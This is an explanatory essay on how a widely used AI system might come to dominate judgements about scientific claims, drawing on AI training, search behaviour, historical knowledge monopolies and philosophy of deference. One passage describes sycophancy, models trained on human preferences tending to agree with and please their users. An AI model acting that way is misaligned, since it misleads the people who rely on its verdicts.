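# Epistemic Dominance by an AI System: Authority over Scientific Claims and the Place of Human Judgement

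## What the concern is and what would have to be true

A source has epistemic dominance when its verdicts about what is true outweigh or replace most people's own judgement and the verdicts of rival sources. The concern is that a widely used AI system could gain this dominance over scientific questions, that it would reject some correct new claims, and that people would believe it.

Suppose a small laboratory finds that a protein which every textbook lists as harmless waste causes a common kidney disease. The finding is correct, but only one paper supports it, and forty years of reviews contradict it. A patient asks a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use, and reads that the claim conflicts with established evidence. A science journalist asks the same chatbot about the paper before pitching a story, gets much the same answer, and pitches something else. An officer at a funding body,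 with three hundred applications to sort, asks it about the laboratory's request for money to repeat the experiment, and turns the request down. None of them has been foolish, because most single papers that contradict forty years of reviews are wrong. But in this case nobody repeats the experiment, almost nobody writes about the finding, and the written record on kidney disease has barely changed when the developer trains the next version of the chatbot.

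The term "epistemic dominance" has no settled originator or definition, and several other terms, none of them standard, cover parts of the same idea. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) uses "epistemic centralization" for the replacement of many visible sources by one synthesised answer. "Epistemic lock-in" emphasises the end state, in which a belief stays dominant even when contrary evidence arrives. "Knowledge monopoly" is older than AI and means control by one person, institution or system over what passes for knowledge in a society. It suggests an owner, which dominance need not have. *On Epistemic Domination* (2025), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), discusses a broader concept with an almost identical name, the power that anyone gains by controlling the flow of evidence to others.

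### Four links

For the kidney story to come true, four things have to hold at once.

1. Reach: most people get their information on the question from one system, or from several that answer alike.
2. Misjudgement: the system's verdict on a new and correct finding is wrong.
3. Deference: people believe the verdict because the system gave it, without judging the evidence themselves.
4. Failure of correction: the error survives the arrival of better evidence.

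Any of these links can hold while the others fail. The staff of one hospital might defer completely to a diagnostic program that no other hospital uses. A chatbot might misjudge every new paper in nephrology and do no harm because nephrologists ignore it. An error that everybody believes might last only two weeks, until the developer ships an update. The later sections therefore test each link separately.

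User counts can overstate an AI system's reach as a scientific authority. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, counts more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), but someone who asks for a recipe or a cover letter is not relying on it for scientific claims. Reach also does not require a single company. Hallgren (2026), in *Open Problems in AI-Mediated Epistemic Resilience*, argues that systems that appear diverse can be coupled in hidden ways. For instance, models from different companies that learned from the same text could make the same mistake. They would then be a monoculture, a community whose members share sources or methods and therefore errors. Present systems do draw on different websites, however. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, sent 11,000 real search queries to several systems and compared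 the hundred web domains that each cited most. The list for an OpenAI model with web search overlapped by only 24% with the list for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results.

Deference is not in itself a fault, since nearly everyone has to rely on others for medical knowledge. An epistemic authority is a source whose word people treat as a reason to believe something, such as a good doctor. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) starts from the premise that AI systems increasingly outperform human experts and examines when it is rational to defer to them. The paper's concern is blind deference, which would pass a system's hidden errors and biases on to the people who rely on it.

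The argument that correction would fail mostly relies on a feedback loop, where a system learns from people whose beliefs it has already shaped. In *AI and Epistemic Risk*, the media scholar John Wihbey tells Hendrix (2024) about a loop in which an AI system leads people to believe something, they talk and write accordingly, and what they write goes back into the model.

The probability that all four links hold depends on how closely they are related. If each has a one in two chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is one in sixteen if they are independent and one in two if they always occur together. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, since deference leaves fewer people who might notice an error, and reach increases the share of new text that repeats it. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a review by thirty researchers, similarly concludes that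 the three mechanisms it studies (persuasion, the handing over of mental work to machines, and feedback loops) probably amplify one another. It also suggests that AI could do more than any earlier tool to improve how people form beliefs, though not by default. However closely the links are related, the chance that all four hold can't be higher than the chance that the least likely one does, so good evidence against any one of them is evidence against the concern.

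### How a language model arrives at a verdict

A language model is the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots. Its developer trains it on large amounts of text to produce text. When somebody asks whether the kidney protein causes disease, the model's answer depends on the text it learned from, any documents it looks up, and a later round of training that shaped how it answers. It does not consult a register of accepted facts.

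The model is first trained to predict how text continues across an enormous body of writing, so it readily reproduces whatever that writing repeats often and consistently. On the kidney question, the writing includes decades of textbooks, exam answers and patient leaflets that support the old view, and a single paper that contradicts it. A careful reader would ask which side has the better experiment. A model may also compare the evidence if given the paper, but nothing in the prediction task itself makes one decisive experiment count for more than a thousand paragraphs repeating the old view. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri, 2026) describes more generally how generative AI turns the majority's way of knowing into the default and every other way into a deviation. That essay is about discrimination, minority cultures and democratic debate. A laboratory with an odd result is hardly in the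 same social position as a minority culture, but it is in the same statistical position, so the model will probably discount its finding.

It may also miss the finding altogether. Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which nothing published was in its training data. The gap between cutoff and release can be short. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the developer's reference page for a model released in September 2026, gives a cutoff of June 2026, but it also lists a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a cutoff of February 2025. The date is also less precise than it sounds. On that page it means the point through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", but according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Haiku 4.5 was trained on data up to July 2025. The training data therefore includes about five months of text beyond the point to which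 the developer vouches for the model's knowledge. A plausible reason is that much of the writing about those months had not yet appeared, and writing about a discovery can take years to appear.

The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the standing instructions for Claude 4.6 included a sentence stating that Donald Trump was the current US president, inaugurated in January 2025. He explains that without it the model would deny this, because of its training cutoff and what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Yet Anthropic lists the 4.6 models' training data as running to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. The fact was therefore very probably in the training data, but was outweighed by an older and more common pattern that it resembled. Willison based his explanation on the published instructions rather than a test, and the example doesn't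 involve a scientific result. Still, a correct finding that resembles an old, discredited one would seem to run the same risk of being denied.

The obvious fix is retrieval, which means looking up documents, usually by web search, to use in an answer. It works for recent facts. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which search made models more accurate on time-sensitive questions. But the model has to decide to search. Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, an anonymous and unconfirmed copy of one chatbot's instructions, contains a rule to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, however confident the model is. Its examples include who holds a role, what something costs and whether a law still applies. A question about the cause of a kidney disease does not look like these, and a model that treats the answer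 as settled may never find the paper.

If the model does search, its answer depends heavily on which sources it picks. In the *Answer Bubbles* experiment, the OpenAI model cited a median of three sources per answer, and encyclopedias and other reference works supplied 27.3% of its citations, against roughly 10% for Google's ordinary results and for AI Overviews. Encyclopedias are good at keeping out nonsense but slow to include discoveries. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% rarer when the model could search than when it could not, and 60% rarer in AI Overviews. Huang and colleagues describe this as a loss of hedging while confident language survives, but their own counts show that words of certainty also fell, by about 30% and 50%. The 60% figure also compares two companies' models, so search cannot be the whole explanation. The OpenAI model was GPT-4o-mini, which is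 small and old by the standards of late 2026. Still, the result suggests how a summary could lose a phrase like "one recent study may point the other way".

Retrieval can also fail by letting in bad claims too easily. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary in a Harvard journal on misinformation, opens with this case.

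The last step is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. People compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Some developers also train on a written statement of the behaviour they want. The 20,000-word *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out Anthropic's intentions for its model's values and conduct. Lawfare reports that the company uses it in both supervised learning (training on examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Wihbey told Hendrix that learning from human feedback seems to improve models quite a bit, but he doubted that it could cover the full range of human knowledge. New findings are difficult for this method because someone who compares two answers about kidney disease, and knows only the textbook, will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with the textbook.

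The same training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please its user. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that a satisfied user is poor evidence that a system supports good thinking over the long run. A sycophantic model too readily accepts what its user already believes, so the head of the kidney laboratory may read that the result is a breakthrough while her rival reads that it is an artefact. This is bad for both of them, but it also counts against dominance, because a system that agrees with everyone does not lead them all to the same verdict.

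### From many sources to one answer

A model's verdict matters more if people see nothing else, and a common argument is that chatbots cause this. Gutoreva and colleagues give the fullest version. For most of the digital era, they write, people typed a query, got a ranked list, and compared the results. The list showed competing views and where they came from, which nudged people to weigh sources against each other. A chatbot searches, filters and weighs sources out of sight, then returns a single synthesis. They argue that the user can then always get an explanation, which feels like understanding, but no longer has the means to audit it.

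Other papers describe how this could happen. *Answer-Reconstruction Search Density* (2026) points out that the process of a web search is visible, since the user reformulates the query, opens results and decides when to stop, whereas a single conversational reply can hide all of these steps. According to *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), trust also shifts, because a search engine's link passes it to the linked site, while a chatbot composes an answer and selects references to support it. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) compares the result to a library where visitors still receive a list of books but seldom walk to the shelves. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) notes that mass media once concentrated the power to decide which knowledge spreads, that the web dispersed it among search engines, feeds and users' own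 posts, and that a handful of language models would concentrate it again, often in private hands.

In the kidney case, a page of search results might have listed the new paper, a rebuttal and a textbook entry, while an AI's synthesis has room for perhaps one sentence about the paper.

Gutoreva and colleagues make this argument in a position paper and concede that nobody has yet directly validated its framework. People also compare search results less patiently than the argument suggests. Elise Silva, an information scientist in the same Hendrix interview, fears that people will lose the hard-won skill of checking sources against one another, but admits that every new technology has prompted such fears and "we're okay still". A single answer can also report a disagreement.

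The best behavioural evidence only partly supports the argument. In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed a panel of people in the United States and Britain who had agreed to have their browsing tracked during February 2026. They grouped each person's searches, page visits and chatbot exchanges into sessions, which ended after thirty minutes without activity. On average, 34.1% of a person's sessions with a chatbot included no visit to any other website, compared with 19.5% of the same people's sessions built around a search engine. Chatbot use was therefore more self-contained, as the argument predicts. But in about two thirds of chatbot sessions people also visited other websites, and they did so more often before turning to the chatbot than afterwards. Iannelli and Ai conclude that no single "answer then exit" pattern describes what people do.

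Several limitations make that evidence less reassuring. A page visit in the same half hour may have concerned a different question. The metering did not cover phone apps. Both authors work for Scrunch AI, a vendor, and they do not disclose the size of the panel. They also left out AI summaries inside search pages, where the contrary evidence is strongest. A Pew Research Center study that Huang and colleagues cite found that people clicked ordinary results about half as often when a summary appeared, and clicked the summary's own sources in 1% of visits.

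### Neither misinformation nor censorship

This concern does not fit under misinformation, which *New sources of inaccuracy* defines as any content that contradicts the best available evidence. In the kidney case, the best available evidence arguably still favours the textbook on the day the paper appears. By that definition, the laboratory comes close to spreading misinformation even though it is right, and a chatbot that repeats the textbook is not spreading any.

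A dominant system may be right about nearly everything, which makes it reasonable to defer to it. Its rare errors should cluster where the written record lags behind the evidence, as it does for new findings. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a related condition, "Epistemia", in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, even when the system has its facts right. The paper also claims that generative systems have no internal place where claims can be tested or withdrawn. That seems too strong for a system that can look up a document and change its answer, but people who receive only conclusions still get no practice in telling good ones from bad.

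Censorship also differs because it needs a censor. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts censorship and propaganda, which work through identifiable mechanisms, with a gradual erosion of the ways a society forms and checks its knowledge, for which no single AI product is responsible. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, likewise trace hidden influences, which wider social dynamics can then amplify, to the ordinary process of building AI systems. In the kidney story, nobody at the developer has heard of the protein. There is no order to rescind or list of forbidden claims to leak, and the laboratory would have trouble even finding out that something had gone against it. A company or government that controlled a system with this much reach could still distort its verdicts on purpose later, and people already used to accepting them would have little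 reason to notice.

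## Historical cases of knowledge monopolies

The laboratory in the kidney story has predecessors. Established authorities have dismissed correct findings for decades, sometimes centuries, and those cases are the best evidence of how long an error can last and what removes it. The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis introduced the theory of knowledge monopolies in *Empire and Communications* (1950) and added more detailed history a year later.

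### Innis on media and monopoly

Innis (1951) argues in *The Bias of Communication* that when writing material is scarce or a script takes years to learn, the few people who can write decide what to record and teach, and everyone else depends on them. The priests of Egypt and Babylon held this position through hieroglyphs and cuneiform. According to Innis, such a monopoly grows rigid, and its writing drifts away from ordinary speech, until a cheaper medium or a simpler script undermines it. This usually happens at the margins, where people have less stake in the old skill. For example, peoples on the edges of these two empires developed an alphabet of 22 consonants from only a few simple Egyptian signs.

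Innis's fullest example is medieval Europe. According to Innis, the Arab conquests cut off the supply of Egyptian papyrus, and western scribes turned to parchment, which any farming region could make from animal skins. Parchment was durable but expensive. Monasteries could afford it, and the Benedictine rule made preserving books a sacred duty. A text on an old papyrus roll survived only if somebody copied it into a parchment book, and the monks mostly chose scripture and the Church Fathers. Innis describes this recopying as a thorough system of censorship, although it worked without a list of banned titles.

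Paper weakened the monasteries' hold on written knowledge. It reached Baghdad from China in the eighth century, and Italian workshops were making it by the thirteenth. By the end of the fourteenth, it cost a sixth as much as parchment in Italy. Merchants, lawyers and universities could now produce writing outside the monasteries, and more of them wrote in their own languages instead of Latin. The church fought back by founding the Inquisition and persecuting the Waldensians for translating the New Testament. In the large cities, guilds of copyists had also built a monopoly, and the high price of their books made it worthwhile to invent a way to copy by machine. Printing appeared in Germany, where the copyists had little control. Printers needed buyers, so they printed Bibles and pamphlets in local languages, and the church lost its monopoly over scripture.

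Innis concedes in his preface that his bias as an economist may have led him to stretch the theory of monopoly too far. The papyrus step is too neat, because the papal chancery was still writing on papyrus in the eleventh century. His own account of China also complicates the theory. Paper was available there long before it reached Europe, yet it strengthened a scholarly class, because ordinary writing required four to five thousand characters. A cheap medium evidently does not break a monopoly while few people have the skill to use it. Innis also thought that one monopoly could give way to another. He thought the printing press had produced a new one, and he expected radio to favour centralisation and planning.

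### Three findings that had to wait

Three scientific cases show more precisely who dismissed the evidence and for how long. They are famous because the dismissed view won. Most rejected ideas were wrong, and hardly anyone remembers them, so rejecting surprising claims can look foolish in the history books even if it is nearly always correct. The sample is also biased in the opposite direction, because it leaves out errors that nobody ever corrected.

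Galen, a Greek physician of the second century, wrote the anatomy that European and Islamic medicine relied on for some 1,300 years. Roman custom kept him from dissecting people, so he dissected monkeys, pigs and oxen and assumed that humans were much the same. He wrongly claimed that the human lower jaw has two bones and that the base of the human brain has a net of fine vessels like the one in sheep and cattle. Anyone with a skeleton could check the jaw. Around 1200 the scholar Abd al-Latif al-Baghdadi did so in Egypt, where a famine had left heaps of bones. He reported that he and his companions had examined more than two thousand skulls and found a single bone in every jaw, but his report changed almost nothing.

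Professors of medicine had the authority to dismiss such evidence, and their way of teaching made it easy. Italian universities held human dissections from the fourteenth century, but typically the professor read from a book while an assistant did the cutting. If the body didn't match the book, the professor could say the body was at fault. Andreas Vesalius, who taught at Padua, later admitted that he had been so devoted to Galen that he kept a lamb's or ox's head at hand when he dissected a human one, to show students the net of vessels he couldn't find in the human head. He did his own cutting, and a local judge supplied him with the bodies of executed criminals. His *De humani corporis fabrica* (1543) corrected some two hundred of Galen's statements, with woodcuts detailed enough for a reader in another city to check against a body. Jacobus Sylvius, his old teacher in Paris, replied that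 human anatomy must have changed since Galen's time. Other anatomists repeated the dissections, and most accepted the main corrections within a few decades, more than 350 years after al-Baghdadi examined the skulls. Galen's account of how blood moves lasted until William Harvey refuted it in 1628.

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, owed his authority to the state. He rejected genes, taught that plants pass on changes caused by their surroundings, and promised that chilling moistened seed before sowing would produce larger harvests. Soviet scientists had strong evidence against these claims. Breeding experiments had located genes on chromosomes, and Soviet geneticists were among the best in the world. In 1936 the plant breeder Pyotr Konstantinov and two colleagues reported that several years of trials had shown hardly any gain from chilling the seed. But the Communist Party could overrule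 the scientists. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison three years later. In August 1948 Lysenko told the agricultural academy that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, and universities stopped teaching genetics.

The 1948 Soviet ban on genetics outlived Stalin because Nikita Khrushchev also backed Lysenko. It collapsed after Khrushchev fell in October 1964. During the ban, genetics advanced abroad, and Soviet physicists, whom the state needed, sheltered some geneticists in their institutes. Many Soviet biologists who repeated Lysenko's doctrine never believed it. The case is therefore an example of enforced silence more than deference, and it is relevant to AI mainly where a government dictates what a model may answer.

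Continental drift is the closest match to the kidney story because nobody banned it. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined. He pointed to coastlines that fit together, matching rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, and signs of ancient glaciers in places that are now hot. Most geologists, especially in the United States, preferred to explain the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. At a symposium in New York in 1926, several leading geologists attacked the theory. Rollin Chamberlin of the University of Chicago passed on a colleague's remark that believing Wegener would mean forgetting seventy years of geology and starting again.

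Some of the objections to Wegener's theory of continental drift were sound. The physicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak to move a continent. Wegener also believed that Greenland was moving west by more than ten metres a year, when the true figure is a couple of centimetres. A minority continued to support the theory, including Alexander du Toit in South Africa, where rocks matching those on other continents were easier to see.

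Magnetometers towed behind ships provided the evidence that settled the matter. New ocean floor forms along mid-ocean ridges and, as it cools, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which occasionally reverses. If the floor is spreading, the same pattern of magnetic stripes should appear on both sides of a ridge. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley worked this out in 1963, but two journals rejected his paper. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews published the same idea that year, and by 1966 survey ships had found strikingly symmetrical stripes. Most earth scientists changed their minds within a few years. Continental drift had been dismissed for about half a century, but the decisive measurements did not exist for much of that time, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to stubbornness.

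### Stars and large fields

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Continental drift does not fit this pattern, since many of the geologists who accepted it in the 1960s had learned as students to reject it. The evidence for a scientific revolution may be too strong to resist for long, so *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested Planck's idea on ordinary biomedical research. Of 12,935 eminent life scientists, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. An algorithm that groups papers by content, ignoring who cites or works with whom, identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these 452 had recently published. Azoulay and colleagues then compared the flow of papers in those subfields before and after each death with the flow in 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent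 scientists were still alive.

After a star scientist died, the number of papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. The rise was largest among the most cited papers, with non-collaborators producing about 38% more papers that ended up in the top 1% by citations for their year. These non-collaborators came mostly from outside the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer literature and seldom built on the star's work.

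The star scientists do not seem to have blocked outsiders directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to deter outsiders. The influx of outsiders after a star's death also looked weaker where the star's former co-authors held positions of influence, though several of those differences are too imprecise to rely on.

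If that is right, an authority can hold back rival ideas without judging them. A test of an AI system's verdicts would miss this kind of harm, because it cannot include papers that nobody wrote. But the harm in the biomedical case is uncertain. The newcomers' papers did not generally overturn the accepted views of the subfields they entered. The newcomers also published no more in total than before, so other subfields lost some of the papers that these subfields gained. Azoulay and colleagues decline to say whether society benefits.

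Ideas can also become entrenched when a field publishes a large number of papers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They ranked the fifty most cited papers in each subject every year and measured the correlation between each year's ranking and the next, where 1 means the order did not change. The correlation was 0.25 in a field that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that published 100,000. Citations also became more concentrated as fields grew. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1% received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year they received 16.7%, and the share going to the least cited half had fallen from 43.7% to a little over 20%.

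New papers in large fields were also less likely to displace old ones. Chu and Evans counted a paper as disruptive if most later papers that cited it did not also cite the work it built on. The share of disruptive papers was 49% in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 13% in fields with 100,000.

Chu and Evans blame overload for the stable list of most cited papers in large fields. Readers and reviewers with too much to read judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors tie their work to the famous ones to get it published. Even veteran researchers cited the standard papers more often as their field grew, so the training of newcomers can't be the whole explanation. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans also consider whether fields settle on fruitful foundations as they age. They cannot rule this out, though field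 size still had an effect after they accounted for the passage of time. A stable list does not prove that a field is in error. Many of the most cited papers in science describe laboratory methods, and people keep citing them because the methods work.

### How monopolies form and end

Dominant views lasted longest where checking them required scarce or expensive resources. A large parchment book took the skins of a small flock, anatomists needed corpses, and geologists needed ships. Gatekeepers such as monks choosing what to copy, party officials and journal referees made these views even harder to challenge. The holders of the accepted view also trained the people who would judge its challengers. Vesalius, who was trained in Galen's anatomy, at first used a lamb's head to demonstrate vessels that Galen had described but that humans do not have.

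Recovery usually began where the gatekeepers had little power. Printing started in Germany, Vesalius worked in Padua rather than Paris, and continental drift had defenders in South Africa. New methods or instruments, such as illustrated dissection and the magnetometer, then let doubters check the claims themselves. Turnover among the gatekeepers mattered less consistently. Lysenko lost power when his patron did, and biomedical subfields opened up to outsiders after a leading scientist died, but most geologists came to accept drift within their lifetimes. These cases are few and were all chosen in hindsight, so they suggest conditions to look for rather than laws.

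By several of these measures, AI is easier to correct than any of the earlier authorities. A developer can update a model in weeks, whereas nobody could revise Galen's books after he died. Competing companies have a reason to publicise each other's mistakes. The kidney paper will stay online even if no chatbot mentions it, while a papyrus roll that nobody copied rotted away. If another laboratory produced decisive evidence, models' answers would probably change at least as fast as the geologists' views did.

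But a quick update helps only after somebody has noticed the error, and al-Baghdadi's skulls show that good evidence can exist for centuries without reaching anyone who could use it. In the kidney story, the decisive experiment never takes place because the funding officer trusts the chatbot. Competition may also protect less than it appears to. Geologists in Johannesburg and New York studied different rocks and had different teachers, so a theory rejected in one city could survive in the other. Several models trained on the same text might all reject it. Replacing a model also differs from losing a star scientist if the new model learns from much the same record.

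The largest difference is reach. Galen's readers were a small, trained group of physicians, and patients met his ideas only through them. A chatbot answers patients, journalists and funding officers directly, and AI systems now also write encyclopedias. Innis's remark that reading, unlike writing, implies "a passive recognition of the power of writing" applies to asking a chatbot a question, which takes no special skill and often no money. Building a leading model, however, takes resources that few organisations have. Cheap access to answers could therefore spread while control over how they are produced stays concentrated, much as paper spread in China without weakening scholars' control of the script.

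## Philosophical arguments about deferring to a machine

Nearly everyone who believes that smoking causes lung cancer has never looked at the data. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists this belief first among many he holds without having the evidence, and argues that such beliefs are still rational. On his account, a person has good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. Nobody can check everything themselves, because life is too short and much of the evidence takes years of training to understand. Anyone who tried would have cruder and less reliable beliefs, so Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

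Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took about 50 more, and one of the five groups that analysed the results spent another 60. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was reached. A later paper from CERN, the European physics laboratory, had 5,154 authors, according to Scientific American's *Our Trust in Science Is Complicated*. Hardwig thinks we must accept either that people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence themselves, or that only the community as a whole knows them.

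Hardwig also sets limits on this trust. A chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. In the kidney story, the chain runs from the patient through the chatbot and the textbooks to researchers who had evidence but had never seen the new experiment. Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an expert who is biased, lying or giving in to pressure from colleagues, and to suspend judgement when experts disagree. Neither exception helps the patient much, because the chatbot has no obvious motive to lie and its answer does not present the question as open.

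### Letting an authority replace one's own reasons

*Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) summarises and defends the strongest view of how far deference should go, which Zagzebski calls the preemption thesis. The thesis is that the fact that an authority believes something should replace a person's own reasons on the question, rather than be added to them as further evidence. On this view, a patient who blames coffee for her headaches should give her own observations about coffee no weight if her neurologist disagrees.

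The best argument for preemption, which Zagzebski takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, concerns track records. Suppose the neurologist is right nine times in ten and the patient six times in ten. If the patient always follows the neurologist, she too will be right nine times in ten. If she overrules him whenever she feels sure, and cannot tell in which of those disagreements she is right, her record will probably fall below his. Zagzebski mainly aimed to defend traditional authorities such as the Catholic Church, but she accepts that an inanimate object such as a GPS can be authoritative, so the argument does not require a human expert.

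The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that a person can also suspend belief, which avoids error even if it misses some truths. Zagzebski replies that an authority can recommend suspending belief too, and that following this advice still gives the better record. In the kidney case, complete deference would have done the laboratory no harm if the chatbot had answered that one new study had reopened the question.

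*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) reviews the standard objections to preemption. The simplest is that authorities do not know everything. When the philosopher Józef Bocheński was learning to fly, he calculated that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and walked off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but he had no way to know whether the instructor had considered his reasons. Two defenders of preemption, Constantin and Grundmann, reply that an authority loses its special standing on any question that a layperson can settle equally well. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, anyone can look up and check. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would then lose authority even when people do see the comet.

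Another objection, from probability, is that preemption wastes information. If a doctor's opinion supports a diagnosis and the patient has separate evidence for it, the two together usually support it better than the opinion alone. Jennifer Lackey objects that people who grow up among white supremacists will choose authorities from that community, and if they preempt, they throw away the reasons that might have led them out. Jäger points out that a racist leader is not an authority if the word implies really knowing more, but he concedes that people will still defer to the wrong people. His own objection is that preemption leaves no room for understanding. A good teacher wants pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong, which they cannot do if they replace it with the teacher's word.

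For new scientific findings, the most serious of these objections is that authorities do not know everything. A new result is the kind of reason an established authority may not have considered.

### When the authority is an AI system

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange applies this debate to machines. He argues that an AI system can be an epistemic authority without having beliefs or intentions, as long as it is much better placed than its user to find the truth in some domain and can help the user find it. The track-record argument then looks even stronger for machines than for people, since some specialised systems make fewer errors than experts and do not get tired.

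But Lange thinks the objections also grow stronger. A system with an excellent record and hidden workings can seem infallible, so users assume it has already taken their reasons into account. People can catch a bad human authority by noticing hesitation, contradictions or broken professional norms, and he argues that AI systems give fewer such signs. A doctor who sets aside her own reasoning in favour of a colleague's can usually reconstruct the colleague's reasons, but a program may give her a diagnosis without any.

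These points apply better to a program that reads X-rays than to a chatbot, which explains its answers and can express doubt. Still, the explanation may not describe what produced the answer, and Huang and colleagues found that a model used tentative words less often when it could search the web.

Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, in which the system's output counts as one reason among others, though often a weighty one. By default the user still defers. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in four circumstances:

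- The question lies outside the domain in which tests have shown the system to be reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The head of the kidney laboratory clearly has reasons of that last kind. So does the funding officer, if the officer reads the application, which describes an experiment that the chatbot may have no information about. The patient has no such reasons to weigh against the answer and should probably defer. Lange's view would therefore protect the grant without requiring patients to become experts in kidney disease.

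But dominance would weaken this protection. If rival sources lose their audience, or learn from the same text, fewer comparably reliable authorities will be left to disagree. Users also need enough skill to recognise a reason the system missed. Lange argues that his view preserves this skill by keeping experts involved, but this works only if experts follow his advice.

Lange admits that few current AI systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in a domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to tell when to stop deferring. Medical imaging programs that have passed rigorous clinical trials come close. A chatbot that answers questions about everything has no obvious domain in which it can be tested, so by this standard much of today's deference to chatbots on scientific questions is premature.

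### Whether a language model can know anything

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc take the more radical position that a language model is not a knower at all. They describe its writing as a random walk through a network of words, in which each step depends on how likely a word is to follow the text so far. The same process produces true and false sentences, so they regard a made-up fact as normal output rather than a malfunction.

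They compare this process with human judgement at seven stages. People perceive the world, interpret situations, draw on experience, have goals, reason about causes, notice their own uncertainty, and care about being wrong. Models, they argue, have only statistical substitutes for these. They therefore distinguish Epistemia, in which plausibility replaces evaluation, from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even against correct evidence. They see automation bias as excessive trust in a source that could in principle deserve trust, and they argue that a language model is not such a source. In their view, more accurate models would make Epistemia worse, because people would more easily mistake fluency for knowledge.

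This argument matters less for deference than it first appears. People sensibly rely on a thermometer, which knows nothing, because somebody has tested it. Hardwig's formula needs adjusting because a source without beliefs has no reasons of its own, but a user can still have good reasons to think its output is reliable. The paper also claims that models lack genuine reasoning and tend to stay within familiar patterns of language. That claim is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results that models found in 2026, which no existing text contained, though those results don't settle whether models have beliefs.

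In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) assumes that current AI systems have no mental states and so cannot literally give testimony. Bell nevertheless proposes reasoning about them as if they were human witnesses, while keeping track of where the comparison fails. A user can then ask how to choose between two chatbots that disagree, much as one would with two doctors, without first deciding whether either chatbot knows anything.

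### An accurate judge that loses half the discoveries

According to the track-record argument, people should defer to whichever judge is right most often. This can be poor advice for surprising scientific claims.

Suppose that 2,000 surprising claims appear in a year and that 5% of them, or 100, are true. A single judge assesses them all and rejects 95% of the false claims and 50% of the true ones. It correctly rejects 1,805 false claims and accepts 50 true ones, so it is right about 1,855 of the 2,000 claims, or 92.75%. It wrongly accepts 95 false claims and rejects 50 true ones. Only 2.7% of the claims it rejects are true.

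Anyone who believes one of the judge's rejections will therefore be right more than 97% of the time, yet the judge has rejected half of the year's discoveries. These misses lower its accuracy score only slightly because true claims are so rare. A judge that rejected every surprising claim unread would score higher, at 95%, and would miss every discovery. The rejections are also less informative than they look, since each lowers the chance that a claim is true only from 5% to 2.7%.

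Suppose there are five judges, each as good as the first, whose errors are independent. The chance that all five reject a true claim is 0.5 to the fifth power, or 3.1%. The chance that at least one accepts a false claim is 1 minus 0.95 to the fifth power, or 22.6%. How often the group errs depends on how many judges a claim has to convince.

| Arrangement | True claims kept, of 100 | False claims kept, of 1,900 | Correct verdicts |
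|---|---|---|---|
| One shared judge | 50 | 95 | 92.75% |
| Five independent judges, one acceptance is enough | 97 | 430 | 78.4% |
| Five independent judges, majority decides | 50 | 2 | 97.4% |
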